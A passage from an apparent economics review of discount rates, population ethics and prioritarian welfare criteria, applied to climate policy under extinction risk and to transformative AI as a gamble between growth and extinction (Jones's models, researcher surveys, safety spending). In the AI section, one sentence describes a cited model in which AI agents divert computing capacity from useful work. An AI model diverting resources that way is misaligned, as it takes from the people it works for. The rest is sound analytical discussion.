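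$$r = \delta + \eta g.$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate on consumption, δ is the discount rate on utility and $g$ is the growth rate of consumption. The parameter η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to her if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics set δ at 0.1 per cent a year to allow for extinction. With that δ, η at 2 and growth of 1.5 per cent, $r$ is 3.1 per cent, and a dollar in a hundred years is worth about 4.5 cents today. With no growth, it would be worth 90 cents, so most of the discount comes from the assumption that later people will be richer.

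Small differences in the discount rate greatly change the present value of distant benefits. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that a billion dollars in a hundred years is worth 370 million today at a rate of 1 per cent, but only 7.6 million at 5 per cent. After Stern's review, economists argued mainly about δ, the rate of pure time preference. Some wanted it to reflect only the probability of extinction, while others wanted a higher value that fits the returns people accept in financial markets.

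Fleurbaey and Zuber object that η has to represent aversion to risk, aversion to inequality and willingness to move consumption over time, so a planner who uses the formula cannot be more averse to inequality than people are to risk. The formula also leaves out population ethics. For example, subtracting a fixed critical level from everyone's utility does not change the discount rate.

### What an EPEDE planner adds

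To find the discount rate for an EPEDE planner, Fleurbaey and Zuber compare a small gain for a particular person in the future with a small gain for someone alive now. In any state where the future person exists, the value of her gain is the product of three quantities:

$$\mu = u'(c)\,\varphi'(u), \qquad \nu = \frac{\alpha(n)}{n}, \qquad \xi = \frac{1}{\varphi'(\mathrm{EDE})}.$$

The first is her priority, which is higher the less she consumes. The second is the population weight per person, where $n$ counts everybody who ever lives in that state. The third rises with the EDE of the whole population, and so with how well everyone is doing overall.

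The weight on her gain, relative to the same gain for the living person, is then

$$D = P_j \times \frac{\langle\mu_j\rangle_j}{\mu_i} \times \frac{\langle\nu\rangle_j}{\langle\nu\rangle} \times \frac{\langle\xi\rangle_j}{\langle\xi\rangle} \times C.$$

The living person is $i$ and the future person is $j$, who exists with probability $P_j$. Angle brackets mean an average over all states or, with a subscript $j$, over only the states in which $j$ exists. $C$ corrects for correlations between the quantities. If $j$ lives $t$ years from now, the discount rate is approximately $-\ln(D)/t$, so each factor of $D$ adds its own term to the rate.

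The ten-generation gamble shows how the factors work. Suppose society takes it at an extinction risk of 0.3, the square root is φ, and α = √n. We can compare a small gain in utility for one of the later generations, if it comes to exist, with the same gain for the living generation:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability that the later generation exists | 0.70 |
| Its priority, at a utility of 3 instead of 1 | 0.58 |
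| Population size when it exists | 0.61 |
| Social welfare when it exists | 1.14 |
| Covariance | 1.14 |
| All factors multiplied | 0.32 |

A utilitarian would stop at 0.70. The EPEDE planner goes lower because the later generation would be better off than the living one, and because it exists only when nine other generations also exist and share the population weight.

The priority factor extends Ramsey's ηg. If consumption grows at a known rate, η is between 0 and 1 and φ is the square root function, this part of the discount rate becomes $\tfrac12(1+\eta)g$. With η at 0.5 and growth of 2 per cent, it rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent. If consumption were shrinking by 2 per cent a year, it would fall from −1 to −1.5 per cent, because descendants would be poorer and so would get extra weight. When consumption might either grow or shrink, extra aversion to inequality can raise or lower the rate.

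**Population size.** Someone who lives later can exist only if humanity has lasted long enough, so on average she belongs to a larger total population. Fleurbaey and Zuber work out the effect for a constant extinction risk and a total population, including the dead, that grows at a steady rate. Let $n$ now stand for that growth rate, and let α be the total population raised to the power κ. If humanity reaches year $t$, its prospects from then on look just as they do today, except that every possible total is $(1+n)^t$ times larger. The average population weight per person is therefore smaller by a factor of $(1+n)^{(1-\kappa)t}$, which adds

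$$(1-\kappa)\ln(1+n)$$

to the discount rate. The extinction risk cancels out of this term.

With κ at 0.5 and growth of 1 per cent, the term is about 0.5 percentage points a year. This is five times Stern's allowance for extinction, and it alone reduces the weight on a gain a century from now to 61 per cent. With κ at 1, the term is zero. A bounded population weight, which an EPEDE planner needs to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, behaves like κ = 0 once the population is large, so it adds almost the full 1 percentage point. Bommier and Zuber's planner also discounts at a rate above the extinction risk, but she does so because she wants to avoid catastrophes.

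If annual births levelled off, though, the total number of people who had ever lived would grow by a smaller percentage each year, so the population term would shrink towards zero for very distant recipients.

The social welfare factor usually lowers the discount rate if people are better off in the futures where the recipient exists, because the EDE depends more on a worse-off person when others are doing well. For example, in a population of two under the square root, a small gain to someone with a utility of 1 raises the EDE twice as much if the other person has 9 as it does if the other person also has 1.

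In the gamble, the covariance correction arises because success brings both a large population and high welfare. Averaging the two separately exaggerates the value of a gain for the living generation, because each of its members counts most in the extinction state, where welfare is low. A further correction applies when the recipient's own welfare is uncertain. It lowers the discount rate if she tends to be badly off when society is doing well.

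Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest, as an intuition for further research to test, that this could justify a lower discount rate for climate policy than for other investments, because climate policy protects vulnerable people whose fortunes may run opposite to those of the rich. A project such as flood protection also helps a larger number of badly off people when things go wrong. That can outweigh the correction, which could otherwise seem to favour helping the poor in prosperous futures over helping them in bad ones.

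### The dismal theorem and the bright futures

Correlations with social welfare matter most when growth is very uncertain. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued in his "dismal theorem" that a small chance of disaster could make an extra dollar for later generations almost infinitely valuable. In Fleurbaey and Zuber's restatement, the value of an extra dollar to people who live $t$ years from now rises exponentially as the growth rate falls. If the distribution of growth rates has a fat tail, the probability of very low growth falls much more slowly than that value rises. The expected value of the dollar is then infinite, and the discount rate approaches −100 per cent.

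Suppose η is 2 and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that consumption will fall to a thousandth of today's level. An extra dollar would then be worth a million times as much as it is now. Weighted by its probability, this outcome alone makes a sure future dollar worth at least a hundred times as much as a dollar today.

The argument depends on how much a dollar is worth to people at subsistence. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that if this value is finite, the discount rate stays finite even with a positive probability of falling to subsistence. But a planner who uses φ can make the theorem apply again. If φ is the square root, its slope at 0 is infinite, so any chance that future people will have zero utility can give their gains absolute priority, as long as the EDE is about the same in every state.

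The theorem concerns people who exist and are destitute. Fleurbaey and Zuber remark that extinction would be a more accurate description than destitution for warming of more than 10 or 20 °C. A dollar saved for people who never exist helps nobody, so extinction raises the discount rate instead of sending it towards −100 per cent. The discount rate does not measure the value of preventing extinction, which may still be great.

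Fleurbaey and Zuber show that the dismal result can disappear when the EDE varies across states. In their example, consumption grows at the same unknown rate in every period, everybody in a period consumes the same amount, and nobody's existence is at risk. They use the logarithm as φ, and utility is consumption raised to a power between 0 and 1.

Suppose that utility is the square root of consumption and that history will last 4,000 periods. The growth rate is equally likely to take any value in a given range. The discount rates for someone who lives 100 periods from now are as follows, per period and continuously compounded:

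| Planner | Growth between −2% and 2% | Growth between −10% and 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −0.2% | −3.2% |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 0.0% | −4.0% |
| Summed ex post prioritarian | −0.6% | −7.5% |
| Expected EDE | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Making the worst case worse lowers every discount rate except the expected EDE planner's. She gives almost all the weight to the best futures, so she discounts at nearly 2 per cent, the highest possible growth rate. The EDE is about 500 million times the living generation's utility if growth is 2 per cent throughout, and about one 500-millionth of it if growth is −2 per cent. The logarithm makes ξ equal to the EDE, so a given proportional gain for one generation changes the EDE far more in the good future than in the bad one.

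Anyone using the expected equally distributed equivalent (EDE) criterion should be wary of applying it mechanically. The planner dislikes inequality within each future, but because the criterion averages the EDE across futures, it gives no priority to a future in which everybody is poor over one in which everybody is rich. This leads her to neglect the people a concern for the worst off would seem to protect.

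The example depends on strong assumptions, however. One growth rate has to persist for the whole of history, and history has to extend far beyond the recipient. With 800 periods instead of 4,000, the discount rate is about 1.3 per cent. Growth must also have an upper limit, since a fat tail of very high growth rates would cause new problems. And if many people are very poor in every state, a planner who is strongly averse to inequality will find nearly the same EDE in every state. This could happen if she counts poor past generations. Her discount rate is then close to that of the summed ex post prioritarian, and the dismal theorem can return.

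### Climate policy when warming could end humanity

A discount rate works for small changes in consumption. To compare policies that also change the risk of extinction, a planner has to score whole futures. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues did this with RESPONSE, a model of the economy and the climate, in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (2017). The research appeared in *Climatic Change* as *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (2020).

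The 2017 working paper compares business as usual with two emission paths that limit warming to 3 °C and 2 °C. Méjean and colleagues assume an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year regardless of warming, plus an amount $b$ for each degree of warming above 1 °C. They vary $b$ from zero to 1 percentage point. At 2 °C of warming, the chance of surviving a century is 82 per cent if $b$ is 0.1 percentage points and 33 per cent if it is 1 percentage point.

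They score each possible history by

$$N^{\beta} \times \text{average of } \big(u(c) - u(\bar c)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of people who ever live and $\bar c$ is a threshold level of consumption. They then take the expected value over possible extinction dates. This is the EPEDE formula with α as population to the power β, but without φ. Total utilitarianism corresponds to β = 1 and average utilitarianism to β = 0. The parameter they call inequality aversion is Ramsey's η, which applies to consumption.

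The model does not test ex ante against ex post equity. With β at 1, the score is a plain sum of utilities, so the order of averaging makes no difference. Setting β below 1 changes the value of population size. Consumption on each path is also certain for as long as humanity lasts, so only the date of extinction is uncertain.

Even a tiny effect of warming on extinction risk can change which climate policy is better. Méjean and colleagues first leave out ordinary climate damage, so cutting emissions costs money and its only possible benefit is a lower risk of extinction. With β = 1 and η = 2, business as usual beats the 3 °C path if warming has no effect on extinction risk ($b$ = 0), but the 3 °C path wins if each degree adds 1 in 10 million to the annual risk. When they include ordinary damage, the 3 °C path wins even if $b$ = 0.

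With a background extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity can expect to last about a thousand years. If each degree of warming added even 1 in 10 million to that annual risk, and the added risk lasted, two extra degrees would shorten this expected time by about ten weeks. A large and much richer population would lose those weeks of life. Méjean and colleagues found that they had to run the calculation over 10,000 years, because a shorter horizon could leave out enough of the benefits of avoiding this loss to make business as usual look better.

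### Why inequality aversion cuts both ways

Economists usually expect a planner who dislikes inequality to do less about climate change. Later generations will probably be richer, so asking the living to pay for them widens the gap. Méjean and colleagues found that this can reverse when extinction is possible. With ordinary damage included, and each degree adding 1 in a million to the annual risk, these are the best of the three paths:

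| Weight on population | η of 0.5 or 1 | η from 1.5 to 2.5 | η of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 2 °C | 3 °C | Business as usual |
| β = 0.1 | 2 °C | 3 °C | 2 °C |
| β = 1 | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |

Under average utilitarianism, the familiar pattern holds. Once population has even a small positive weight, the most and the least inequality-averse planners can both choose 2 °C, while those in between choose 3 °C. *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* attributes this to two opposing effects. Higher inequality aversion (η) reduces the welfare the living lose by consuming less, but it also reduces the welfare gained by preventing extinction. The choice of target depends on which falls faster.

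Some simple arithmetic shows why the balance can tip twice. Suppose a living person consumes 10 times the threshold and someone in the distant future would consume 1,000 times the threshold. We can divide the value of the future person's existence by the value of the living person's consumption at the margin:

| Threshold | η = 0.5 | η = 1.5 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the living person's consumption | 19.4 | 6.1 | 50.0 |
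| Equal to the living person's consumption | 18.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

In the top row, a planner with a low η values the future person's existence highly because she counts most of that person's wealth. A planner with a high η gives little weight to wealth or to a sacrifice by someone already far above the threshold, so she cares mainly that another person gets to live above it. A planner with an intermediate η gives little weight to the future person's wealth but still considers the sacrifice a fairly large loss.

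The bottom row shows how much this result depends on the threshold. If a life has to be as good as ours before it adds value, a higher η only makes the future person's existence less important, and the reversal disappears. Where to set the threshold is a question in population ethics, so a planner cannot settle it by deciding how much she dislikes inequality.

### Agreement from opposite sides

In *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023), the same team based an argument about political compromise on the reversal. They looked for the best carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that humanity may still emit, and found that planners with low and high inequality aversion both favour strict limits. In the published paper, the catastrophe may be a sharp fall in population and consumption per person. An earlier draft by Méjean, Pottier and colleagues,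 *When opposites attract*, models it as extinction. The following figures come from that draft.

The draft uses the same criterion as the earlier work and compares 250 carbon budgets, from 400 to 5,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted between 2015 and 2250. The smallest is consistent with 1.5 °C of warming, and the largest leads to more than 6 °C. Méjean and colleagues vary η from 1 to 4.5 and β from 0 to 1.

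If warming does not affect the extinction risk, planners with η at 1.7 or above choose emissions budgets that lead to at least 3 °C of warming. If each degree adds 1 in 10 million to the annual risk, the best budget with η at 2.5 and β at 0.5 falls from 4,600 to 2,800 billion tonnes. With the same added risk and η at 3, the best budget is about 5,000 billion tonnes for an average utilitarian and less than 1,600 billion for a total utilitarian, which is close to what the 2 °C target allows.

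At that level of risk, planners who give some weight to population size choose budgets that may keep warming to about 2 °C if η is close to 1 or above 3. If each degree adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to the annual risk, every planner in the range chooses a budget of 400 billion tonnes. If each degree adds 10 percentage points, they choose larger budgets again, because humanity is unlikely to last long enough to make the sacrifices worthwhile.

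No data exist for estimating these risks. Méjean and colleagues call their calibration illustrative and acknowledge that many people will consider human extinction from climate change highly unlikely. They also assume that the risk depends only on temperature, so in their model wealth and preparation do not reduce it. The convergence is mainly a result about values. People who disagree strongly about inequality may still support the same policy, provided they think that warming could end humanity and that more people living good lives would be better.

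Ex ante and ex post planners might still disagree. The 2017 paper proposes separating risk aversion from inequality aversion as a next step, which would require a planner to choose between ex ante and ex post equity. The saving rate would also have to vary between planners, whereas Méjean and colleagues fix it at 25.8 per cent for all of them. Adler and Treich's cake-eating model suggests that the two kinds of planner would disagree about saving.

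## Transformative AI as a gamble between riches and extinction

Under a strict climate policy, people give up some consumption to make extinction less likely. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could involve the opposite trade, because it might make everyone much richer but might also kill everyone. *The AI Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2024) presents the standard economic model of this choice.

### Growth bought with a risk of extinction

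The 2023 working paper begins with a simple version, in which society decides for how many years, $T$, to use AI. Each year of use makes consumption per person grow at a rate $g$ and carries a risk δ that everyone dies. The planner maximizes

$$e^{-\delta T}\, u\big(c_0e^{gT}\big).$$

The first factor is humanity's chance of survival, and the second is a survivor's yearly utility. Jones gives the dead a utility of 0. All the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. Population size and the discount rate therefore only multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the choice of $T$.

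Another year of AI costs δ$u(c)$ in expected utility and adds $gc\,u'(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the utility of an extra unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which means

$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6. If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year at an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent, $g/\delta$ is 10, and the planner should use AI until $v$ has risen from 6 to 10.

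How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which Jones measures with γ (η in the Ramsey formula).

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 per cent, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should not use AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

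When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. If we set current consumption at 1 and current utility at 6, the limit is 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. Even infinite consumption could raise utility by only a sixth or a twelfth, respectively.

In a second version, society takes a one-time risk of killing everyone when it adopts AI. The planner maximizes the discounted sum of the utilities of everyone alive. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. These are the highest one-time risks she should accept:

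| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain annihilation would be acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing.

In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This makes an enormous difference when γ is 2 or 3, because extra consumption soon stops adding much to a year that is already good, while extra years of life keep adding value. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units".

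He also tries discounting the future much less. Without longer lives, the cut-off for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. With longer lives, the cut-off rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent. The effective annual discount rate is then 0.55 per cent without AI and 0.05 per cent with it, so the same yearly utility is worth 11 times as much in total with AI. This calculation keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. But Jones shows that if the same number of people are born every year instead, and the planner does not discount, doubling their lifespans still justifies an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent.

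### One parameter for risk and inequality

Because Jones's planner adds up utilities, γ has to represent both her aversion to inequality and people's aversion to risk. Suppose someone thinks that log utility describes people's attitudes to risk, but that a dollar should count 100 times as much for a person with a tenth of average consumption. Under log utility, it counts only 10 times as much. Getting to 100 in Jones's model requires raising γ to 2, which also cuts the acceptable extinction risk for 10 per cent growth from about 35 to 4.9 per cent, even though rich and poor share that risk equally.

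Later models do not separate the two either. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work, which raises the risk of a loss common to all firms. Pinter judges policies by human welfare, and in his model workers and owners lose the same fraction of their income. Ruan reviews the wider literature in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) and finds that researchers generally evaluate outcomes by output, productivity, income, consumer surplus or expected utility. No published study appears to have applied the expected EDE criterion to AI. The comparisons below apply both that criterion and summed ex post prioritarianism ("the sum") to Jones's numbers.

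Let $u$ measure well-being, and apply φ to it. In Jones's simple model, everybody has the same utility in each state, so the EDE is just that utility. The expected EDE planner therefore makes the same choice as Jones's planner, however much she dislikes inequality. For a planner who uses the sum, the value of a year of life becomes

$$\frac{\varphi(u)}{\varphi'(u)\,u'(c)\,c} = 2\,v(c)$$

when φ is the square root. It doubles from 6 to 12. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, $g/\delta$ is still 10, so this planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. The expected EDE planner, with the same φ, runs it for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

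The gap is also large for a one-time risk. Suppose AI immediately multiplies everyone's consumption by ten, and ignore the growth that would have happened without it. The highest acceptable risks are:

| γ | Utilitarian and expected EDE | Summed ex post prioritarian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 3.9% |

We can also get the desired weight of 100 without changing γ. With log utility and $\varphi(u) = -e^{-u}$, a dollar counts 100 times as much for someone with a tenth of average consumption. The expected EDE planner still accepts a risk of up to 27.7 per cent, but under the sum the limit drops to 0.2 per cent. The same opinion about inequality can therefore lead to very different levels of caution about extinction.

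The expected EDE planner does react slightly if AI's benefits are unequal. Suppose γ is 2, φ is the square root, and only half of the population gets ten times as much consumption. A utilitarian's limit falls from 13.0 to 7.0 per cent because half of the people gain nothing, and aversion to inequality lowers it only a little further, to 6.9 per cent. With γ at 2, the lucky half has a utility of 6.9 and the other half 6, so their well-being differs too little for φ to have much effect.

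Counting past generations has a larger effect. If the planner also includes an equal number of dead people who each had a utility of 2, the highest extinction risk she accepts when everybody gains falls from 13.0 to 9.8 per cent. That is about halfway to the 6.7 per cent she would accept if she simply added up utilities.

The two criteria also allow different levels of risk when AI would lengthen lives. If successful AI doubles everyone's lifetime utility and failure leaves them with 0, the expected EDE planner accepts a risk of up to 50 per cent, while a planner who uses the sum accepts up to 29 per cent.

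Jones points out that his planner treats the death of 10 per cent of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Many people think extinction is worse, which could justify more conservative cut-offs. But among people already alive, aversion to inequality makes the certain deaths worse than the shared risk. If everybody has a utility of 6, the certain death of one in ten leaves an equally distributed equivalent (EDE) of 4.86, whereas a 10 per cent risk that everyone dies together has an expected EDE of 5.4. If utilities are simply added up, the two are equally bad. Fearing extinction more therefore requires another reason, such as catastrophe avoidance or the later generations that would never exist.

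### When the living are also at risk

Suppose that extinction in the ten-generation gamble also cuts the living generation's lives short, as an AI catastrophe probably would, and lowers its utility from 1 to 0.5. The break-even extinction probabilities become:

| Criterion | Living generation secure | Living generation at 0.5 in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.667 | 0.655 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 0.667 | 0.653 |
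| Summed ex post prioritarian | 0.423 | 0.415 |
| Expected EDE | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| EPEDE, α = n | 0.661 | 0.648 |
| EPEDE, α = √n | 0.719 | 0.675 |
| EPEDE, α constant | any risk below 1 | 0.778 |

The first four criteria count generations that never exist as 0, so one generation's loss of half a unit adds little to the loss of the other nine. That half-unit loss has the largest effect on the planners who care least about missing generations. Without it, a planner with a constant population weight considers extinction as good as the safe course, but the harm to the living gives that planner a reason to avoid extinction.

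The change also means that utilitarianism and ex ante prioritarianism no longer agree. The living generation gains nothing from success and can now lose, so the gamble lowers its expected wellbeing at any level of risk. The generations no longer have the same interest, and the ex ante prioritarian gives slightly more weight to the generation with lower expected wellbeing.

### Setting expert estimates beside the break-evens

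AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the newest large survey of AI researchers, appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 26 per cent of respondents put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

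These are opinions about something unprecedented, and only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied. The survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton calls 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but says that nobody knows how to estimate it. An earlier forecasting tournament gave a much lower figure, about 3 per cent this century, as IDM notes in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

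A 10 per cent risk is far below every break-even risk in the ten-generation gamble, but only because success triples well-being. Under Jones's assumptions, with γ at 2, no amount of consumption could raise well-being by more than a sixth. If success raised the nine later generations from 1 to only 1.17, and extinction still halved the living generation's utility, the break-even risk would be 13.1 per cent under the expected EDE criterion and 7.2 per cent under the sum. The median estimate of 10 per cent lies between the two.

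We can also ask how much richer AI would have to make everyone, in the same one-time version of Jones's model, to justify a 10 per cent risk:

| γ | Utilitarian and expected EDE | Summed ex post prioritarian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 times | 4.1 times |
| 2 | 3 times | no amount is enough |
| 3 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

A planner who gave every researcher's estimate equal weight would use the mean, 18.3 per cent, instead of the median. The two figures for log utility then rise to 3.8 and 20 times, and if γ is 2, no amount of consumption is enough under either criterion.

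Even these figures make AI look too attractive, because they leave out ordinary growth. When Jones includes it, a planner with γ at 2 accepts at most a 7.1 per cent risk for infinite consumption, so she would reject a risk of 10 per cent. If AI also doubled life expectancy, she would accept up to about 30 per cent. AI's effect on people's health therefore matters at least as much here as the choice between the two ex post criteria.

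The survey question also covers outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. Suppose that in such an outcome the living generation keeps its utility of 1 and the nine later generations have a utility of 0.25 each. Ten generations then live whatever happens, so the EPEDE break-even is 0.715 for every population weight, and disagreements about how to count people who never exist no longer affect it.

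### A risk that policy can change

All these comparisons treat the risk as fixed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones asks how much to pay to lower the risk, assuming somebody will develop AI anyway. He starts from the value that US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

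A representative person in the model divides her income between consumption and safety, and cares only about her own expected utility. In the baseline case, the extinction risk over the next ten years is 1 per cent, and safety spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If she also values a future population as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

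Jones doesn't know the true values of these parameters, so he varied them across 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or very hard to reduce. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Everyone in this model pays for safety and shares the risk, so an expected EDE planner who counted only these people would spend the same amount. A planner who used the sum would spend more, because φ gives more weight to losing most of a life, relative to a small loss of consumption. The case for high spending does not depend on equity between generations.

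Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a higher extinction risk makes people less willing to prevent it. They calculate how much weight different decision-makers should give to utility one period later. Let $M$ be the risk of extinction per period and $m$ an individual's risk of dying from other causes. With a constant population, the weights are:

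| Decision-maker | Weight on the next period |
|---|---|
| Selfish individual | (1 − M)(1 − m) |
| Head of a dynasty | 1 − M |
| Genetic lineage | (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α) |
| Social planner, in the long run | 1 − M |

A selfish individual does not distinguish between her own death and the end of humanity. A dynasty can replace its dead with children, so it discounts the future only for the risk of extinction. A genetic lineage falls between the two, because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the lineage a birth preserves (it is unrelated to the population weight α in the EPEDE criteria).

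Extinction would kill people's descendants too, so $M$ reduces the weight on future benefits by the same proportion for everyone. If the perceived risk rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, a dynasty's weight on a benefit 50 years away falls from 0.95 to 0.61. With $m$ at 1 per cent, a selfish individual's weight falls from 0.58 to 0.37. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger makes people more impatient, and so less inclined to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for interventions that people believe will lower the risk.

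That exception covers most of what Jones proposes. Removing a one-time risk of 1 per cent adds about ten years to humanity's expected future if the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, but only one year if the background risk is 1 per cent a year. The paradox therefore holds when a policy leaves most of the danger in place, and Méjean and colleagues found something similar at their highest climate risks. But when the policy removes the danger, a larger danger is a reason to do more. In Jones's model, the best level of spending is 8.3 per cent of GDP when the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, 15.8 per cent when it is 1 per cent, and 23.2 per cent when it is 2 per cent.

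A one-shot gamble also leaves out the option of delay. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further, and only then apply his cut-offs. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024) adds a pause before deployment to Jones's model. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause is optimal for some parameter values.

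In the ten-generation gamble, suppose that society can gamble now at a 10 per cent risk of extinction or wait one generation and gamble at a lower risk. Whichever generation is alive at the time of the gamble has 1 if it succeeds and 0.5 if humanity dies out. Waiting means that one more generation has 1 instead of 3, while the last eight can still have 3. A utilitarian should wait if doing so brings the risk below 3.1 per cent. Under the sum, the threshold is 6.1 per cent. The expected EDE planner waits only if the risk falls below 1.5 per cent, partly because waiting leaves two generations, instead of one, behind their rich successors. A pause of a few years would sacrifice much less, so a much smaller reduction in risk could justify it.
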